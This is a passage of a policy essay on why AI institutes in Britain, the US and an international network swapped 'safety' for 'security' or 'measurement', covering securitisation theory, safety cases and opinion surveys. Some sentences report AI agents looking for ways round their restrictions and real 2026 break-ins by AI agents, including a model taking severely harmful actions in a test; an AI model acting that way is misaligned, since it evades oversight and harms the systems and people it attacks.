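The two bodies probably differ more in funding than in name. The US centre gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

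### Safety, standards or security?

News organisations still describe the US centre as a safety body. The Associated Press called it "the US center for AI safety" in its November headline, and Euronews used nearly the same phrase the next day in *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). Reuters calls it an "AI testing agency" but says it evaluates models "for safety and capabilities".

The centre's task list doesn't include the word "safety", but the journalists' choice is understandable. A headline has to make clear what an organisation does, and few people would guess from the name "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" that it tests whether chatbots can help make chemical weapons. However, the shorthand could lead readers to confuse the centre with the Center for AI Safety, a private non-profit in San Francisco.

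Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (June 2026) takes the word "security" in its headline from a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A committee of the House of Representatives approved the bill unanimously. If Congress passes it in that form, the United States will have replaced "safety" with "security", as Britain did, though in more steps.

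The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee argued about money and staff numbers, and put off deciding the final amount.

The bill would restore the abbreviation CAISI, with the S standing for "security" instead of "standards". Canada's institute is also called CAISI, but its S stands for "safety".

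### The network turns to measurement

The US institute hosted the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They planned to work together in four areas they described as crucial to international AI safety: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

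A little over a year later, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members confirmed the name at a meeting in San Diego and Britain became the coordinator. The press release attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities", which were to help the science of measuring AI keep pace with the technology.

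This explains why the members added "measurement" but not why they removed "safety". They had already planned joint tests and common testing methods in 2024, when they saw both as part of AI safety.

A simpler explanation is that the old name no longer described the members. By December 2025, Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety", so a network of AI Safety Institutes would have had the AI *Security* Institute as its coordinator. The old name had never fitted perfectly, since the founding statement also mentioned other government offices working on AI safety and evaluation. "Measurement" may also have suited the Americans, whose centre has instructions to resist foreign regulation. Countries can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how to regulate it. The press release gives neither reason, however.

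Readers can infer less about the purpose of the work from the new word, because people can agree on how to measure a risk and still disagree about how much of it is acceptable.

Agreeing on a method is still valuable, because small differences in a test can produce very different results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing any given hacking task on one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%. If another institute allows five independent attempts and counts a task as completed when any of them works, it will report

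1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A minister who compared the two reports might think the second institute had tested a much more dangerous model.

The network's first guide to best practice is meant to prevent this sort of misunderstanding. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by AISI, the guide was ready for a meeting in Seoul in 2026. AISI is the British institute, which kept its abbreviation because "safety" and "security" start with the same letter. The guide is for independent testers and explains how to choose what to measure, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep records, and find errors in the test itself.

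Members have also published separate advice on questions they had left open. Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. For an email assistant, that could mean checking which messages it can read and whether it can send anything without approval. The French institute advised testers with little time or money to ask first who will use the results and which findings would change that person's decision.

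Canada's AI safety institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about their methods, but should withhold details that could help people misuse a model, such as successful jailbreaks and test questions about chemical weapons. A security department would recommend secrecy for the same reason, to prevent misuse.

### The institutes that kept "safety"

Only Britain, the United States and their shared network have changed names. Other governments continued to use "safety" for new bodies. Australia announced plans for an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the word and weeks before the network did.

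The table shows the names of seven other national bodies. Singapore and India use the English name officially.

| Country | Name in the original language | English name |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | 인공지능안전연구소 | AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | (English) | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (French) | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
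| India | (English) | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security |
| China | 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 | China AI Safety and Development Association |

France's institute is the only one of the seven with "security" in its English name. The French government founded it under that name in January 2025, shortly before the British announcement, so it did not copy Britain. The name also partly reflects translation, since *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. Canada's institute has the same word in its French name but translates it as "safety". Someone who read only the English names might conclude that France and Canada had taken different sides.

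The Japanese name is less ambiguous. It spells out the English word "safety" phonetically as *sēfuti*, although Japanese has its own word for safety, *anzen*. The Korean name uses *anjeon*, the usual word for safety, whereas Korean computer specialists generally call security *boan*.

China's body is a network of research organisations. Neither it nor India's institute belongs to the international network. Its English name puts safety first, but its Chinese name, literally "China AI development and *ānquán* research network", puts development first. Because *ānquán* covers both safety and security, the organisation could replace "safety" with "security" in English without changing its Chinese name.

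## Does the choice of word affect priorities and public response?

People argue a great deal about how the choice between "safety" and "security" affects AI policy, but there is little direct evidence. No published experiment appears to have compared how two groups respond to the same policy when it is described to one as "safety" and to the other as "security". Surveys show that large majorities support rules made in the name of safety, and studies of official documents suggest that governments use the word for quite different aims.

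### The case for "security"

Governments already have departments, budgets and legal powers for dealing with security threats. An official who hears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon knows which colleagues to call. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security became more involved in AI as awareness of the national security risks grew. It also says that getting one state's institutions to act is usually easier than beginning with talks among many states.

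A measure that one country takes for selfish reasons can still protect others. If the US government makes AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights will also be harder for terrorists to steal.

"Security" also avoids a dispute in American politics. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, accused a non-profit of pushing "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he saw as the Biden administration's censorship on race and gender. Kraus acknowledges that people sometimes use "AI safety" for work on misinformation and diversity. Someone who only wants the government to test whether models can help make nerve agents therefore has a good reason to avoid the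 term.

The protection is limited, though, because "security" can attract the same suspicion. When Howard Lutnick renamed the US centre in June 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

The last argument is that an advertisement for "AI security" work may reach people with long experience of defending networks when one for "AI safety" work does not, although nobody seems to have measured this. These people assume that an opponent will look for the weakest point and try again after a failure. That habit is useful against criminals and against an AI agent that looks for ways round its restrictions.

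### The case against it

Framing AI risk as a security problem directs attention to attackers. Suppose a model that manages an electricity grid forecasts demand wrongly and blacks out a city. Nobody attacked the grid, so an organisation that starts by asking who might attack could overlook the fault. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an April 2025 paper from the AI Now Institute, that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will make national security worse, because the threats and hazards interact.

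The word "security" fits everyday harms even less well. A recruitment model that marks down women involves no attacker and does not threaten the state. "Safety" had come to cover such cases. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, quote the UK institute's 2024 view that safety-relevant properties included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. They also describe a growing concern with milder harms, such as lonely users coming to depend on chatbots. A government can give these subjects to another department, but somebody then has to check that the department takes them on.

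Another objection is secrecy. *High vs. Low AGI*, a 2025 paper on the geopolitics of very capable AI, points out that security establishments can classify information, restrict who takes part in a programme and control the public account of it. Some secrecy is sensible, such as withholding instructions for making a pathogen. But a hospital needs to be able to read test results on how often a model invents drug doses. Moving the work to defence and intelligence bodies also makes it harder for outsiders to challenge.

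Because governments give weight to "security", the word can also be used to argue against regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers who conflate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". The paper quotes Amazon, which told the US government in 2025 that policies favouring technological dynamism and open markets would best serve national security. An official who sees AI as a security matter might therefore demand tests before a model's release, or oppose them because they would slow the race with China.

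### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists address this question with the theory of securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in 1998, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces it to debates in the 1990s about what "security" means. According to the theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone persuades others to treat it as one, not simply because of facts about the world. This licenses measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

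Suppose a minister announces that a rival state's AI could soon disable the country's power grid, and asks parliament for authority to take over the leading AI laboratories in secret. The minister is the "securitising actor", the country is the "referent object" to be protected, the takeover is the exceptional measure, and parliament is the audience. If parliament refuses, the minister has made a "securitising move" that failed. The theory applies even if the rival's AI is as dangerous as the minister says, because the theory concerns what the announcement allowed the government to do.

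Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, marking passages with 30 codes. They distinguish threat language, used to name an opponent and call for urgent action, from risk language, used to look for underlying causes and support precautions and regulation. Two official documents illustrate the difference. The figures are shares of all the codes assigned to each document.

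| Code | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Both documents treat AI as a matter of national security but lead to different policies, which is useful evidence that the word does not determine the response. The comparison is only weak evidence about the cause of the difference, because the researchers chose the texts, and a commission on national security would probably write about the armed forces whatever words it used.

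The theory fits the British renaming only partly. Peter Kyle named criminals and hostile actors as threats and put "security" in the institute's name, but he did not ask for exceptional powers, and the institute still needs companies' consent to test their models. In those respects, the renaming is closer to the language of risk. The American renaming of 2025 fits worse, because Lutnick was objecting to appeals to national security.

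In June 2026 the US government cited national security when it barred foreign nationals from using two Claude models. Its testing body had "standards" and "innovation" in its name at the time, so officials did not need one with "security" in its name to take a drastic security measure.

People who prefer the word "safety" can securitise too. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class this as securitisation on behalf of all humanity. They also point out that many proposals don't need such language. The 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on training and test results. Drug companies and aircraft makers routinely accept similar duties.

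### Safety cases without safety engineering?

Khlaaf and Myers West are more worried about how the word "safety" is now used. They accuse AI developers and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism": taking terms from safety engineering while dropping the standards that gave those terms their meaning.

Their main example is the "safety case". In engineering, this is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Society must first decide how much risk is acceptable. For this, Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared to the risks of routine living. He thought technologists should estimate risks and leave democratic institutions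 to decide whether to tolerate them.

Engineers then turn the tolerable risk into targets for equipment, often using a scale of four "safety integrity levels". At the lowest level, a protective device may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, between 0.001% and 0.01%. If a train needs its emergency brake 50 times a year, a failure rate of 5% means two or three failures a year, while a rate of 0.005% means about one every 400 years. The safety case must include evidence that the brake meets its target.

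According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies skip the decision about how much risk is tolerable and confuse the other steps. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described setting a robustness target based on a safety case, but the target should come first and the safety case should then show that it is met. Other proposals would have developers argue that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or stating how small the chance must be.

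Khlaaf and Myers West think the consequences are worst in the armed forces, where "safety case" is an established term. An officer who sees the term may assume that a system meets military standards. The tests behind the safety case may also be too general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, whereas AI developers often report how a model did on a broad set of puzzles, which is little evidence of how well it picks out targets. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the Israeli military's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models were inaccurate in Arabic.

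They also find a remark JD Vance made in February 2025 ironic. He said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building, starting with "reliable power plants", yet power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering. They argue that Vance could dismiss safety so easily because people in AI had separated the word from this kind of engineering.

The best reply is that the gap is real but the term has probably not lost its meaning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases to AI developers and keeps their basic form, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) agrees with the critics that the safety cases now in use for advanced AI differ from established practice in ways that limit their effectiveness, but it proposes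 repairing them with the older methods. The UK institute already uses some of these methods, including fault tree analysis.

Numerical thresholds are also harder to apply to some AI risks than to brake failure. A threshold makes sense for an X-ray model because an engineer can estimate how often it misses a tumour in a given hospital. Nobody can estimate in the same way how often a stranger will use a general-purpose model to plan an attack. The IAEA has the same difficulty with attacks on nuclear plants.

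In 2025 they also regarded claims about models acting autonomously as speculative, a view that is hard to maintain after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026. But the same incidents support their complaint about thresholds. Anthropic could measure afterwards how often Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in a test that imitated one break-in, but no public body had decided beforehand what rate would be acceptable.

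Fearnley and Habli, who work on safety at the University of York, describe the change in meaning with less alarm. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from psychology, where words such as "bullying" have come to cover both new kinds of behaviour and milder ones. "Safety" in AI now similarly covers injustice and human extinction, as well as lesser effects on people's mood. Fearnley and Habli think this happened partly because AI can do harm that older machines could not. One benefit is that developers who write a safety case have to state which harms they mean, but the broader meaning also leads to more quarrelling within the field.

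Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety does not require a project to follow safety engineering at all. That is a reasonable defence of using the general word "safety", but a weaker defence of using "safety case", because a regulator may rely on that phrase when deciding whether to approve a system.

### Priorities or semantics?

In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argue that the first American renaming changed the institute's purpose. The old institute started from the premise that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". In their view, the new centre put innovation, speed and competition first. They note that in March 2025 OpenAI had asked for the institute to become a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government, so that companies would not have to deal with many sets of state rules.

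They fear that a focus on security and operations, though easy to measure, may be too narrow. In their view, "safety" implies a wider commitment to limiting harm, including long-term harm. They also argue that the government ignored the public. In their analysis of 10,068 comments on the planned AI Action Plan, nearly 94% of civil society respondents favoured the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies supported faster development with fewer limits.

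The comments are poor evidence about the name's effect, because people sent them in before the renaming and those who respond to a government consultation are not typical of the public. But the comments do show that civil society groups and technology companies wanted different things.

Carvão and colleagues argue persuasively that the administration's priorities had changed, as its instructions to resist foreign regulation clearly show. But this doesn't show that the new word changed them. Axios reported that an earlier planned name kept "safety", which suggests that officials may have settled much of the work before they chose the name.

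Kraus gives other reasons to consider more than the word itself. He found that "safety" did not appear in the 2025 statement on AI from the G7 group of rich democracies, and he sees this as part of a wider turn towards the benefits of AI. But he also recounts that France proposed stricter European rules for general-purpose models, then reversed its position within about 18 months, well before Donald Trump's re-election. In the meantime, a promising French AI company, Mistral, had appeared. Commercial interest can change a government's priorities before its vocabulary, which may change later.

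### What the surveys tested

In the largest relevant experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), in who would be in charge (government or companies) and in whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

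Proposals that aimed at safety did better by 12 percentage points (roughly 56% to 44%), about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, while in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference in these preferences between people on the left and right.

This shows that many people value safety when it competes with innovation, but not whether the proposals would have done better or worse if they had offered "security" instead.

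American polls have a different problem, because they often use both words at once. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI then developed more slowly, and 80% of adults said yes, while 9% preferred faster development. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's survey of 1,007 likely voters, 78% preferred mandatory "safety and security standards" and 14% preferred no regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, found support for rules on safety and data security even at the risk of losing America's lead.

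These answers don't show which word people were responding to. But in the Gallup survey, 79% of Republicans supported the rules, so a phrase containing "AI safety" did not put most of them off. The word may put off politicians in Washington more than their voters.

Mentioning a rival seems to matter more. In another survey, Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but 53% did if other countries developed them first. That rise fits the idea that people accept stronger measures when an opponent is named. But the second question gave people a new reason to want the weapons as well as a more threatening description.

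Public response also depends on which risk a message describes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners may therefore gain more by changing which risk they describe than by choosing between "safety" and "security".

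In one direct test of labels, though not of "safety" and "security", researchers asked 2,000 Americans whether society should carefully manage "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that the choice of term did not change the responses. This suggests that not every label has an effect, but "safety" and "security" differ in ways that "AI" and "robots" do not.

The missing experiment would be cheap. Researchers could describe one government institute to everybody, call it the AI Safety Institute for half of the respondents and the AI Security Institute for the others, and ask how much money it should get and whether it should publish its findings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points when about half of people support something, they would need

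(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people in each group, or about 3,100 in all. That is less than a quarter of Lundgren and Tallberg's sample. Such a test would capture the public's first reaction, though not how ministers or engineers behave after working under a name for several years.

### Words in documents, and money

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's public writing and found that mentions of "safety" were rare in 2016–2018 and rose about five-fold in 2023–2024, when the company began to use the word for risk, governance and committees. Because the count only measures how OpenAI presented its work, it can't show whether the amount of safety work also rose five-fold.

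Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at the company that the word keeps in European, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms turned up together more often than chance would predict. Their measure for two words *x* and *y* is

ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y),

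where p is the share of windows that contain a word or both words. It is 0 if the words meet only by chance and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if "safety" is in 10% of windows, "health" is in 10% and both are in 5%, the result is ln 5 / ln 20, or about 0.54.

| Texts | Closest term to "safety" | Next closest |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.517) | security (0.319) |
| United States | robustness (0.383) | reliability (0.342) |
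| China (*ānquán*) | stability (0.242) | evaluation or testing (0.226) |

On this evidence, European officials write about AI safety much as they would about the safety of a consumer product, American officials write about it as an engineering problem, and Chinese officials write about it partly as a matter of social order. Guo and Zhang conclude that governments can agree on the word while regulating different things. The contrast may be less sharp than the table suggests, because a statute like the EU's AI Act and a presidential order would use different vocabulary even if they had the same aims. The double meaning of *ānquán* also makes the Chinese result hard to compare with the others.

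Parliamentary speeches would be a good place to look for an effect of the renamings. In *Framing Migration*, Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify more than 75 years of British debates and found a shift towards security themes such as border control, while talk of social integration declined. For AI, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) assembled 19,411 speeches from 33 national parliaments, but sorted them by whether they dealt with work (5,317 did), not by whether they spoke of safety or security. Researchers could use the collection to check whether British MPs mentioned bias less often, or hostile states more often, after February 2025.

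Even a clear shift toward security in what members of parliament say would not show that the choice of word caused it, because AI models changed over the same period. By 2026 there had been real break-ins by AI agents, and members might have talked more about security whichever word was used.

There is even less evidence on money and hiring. Nobody appears to have compared an institute's budget or job advertisements before and after a name change while controlling for other causes. Britain's criminal misuse team and the proposed increase in the US centre's budget each came together with a name containing "security", so neither shows the effect of the name alone.
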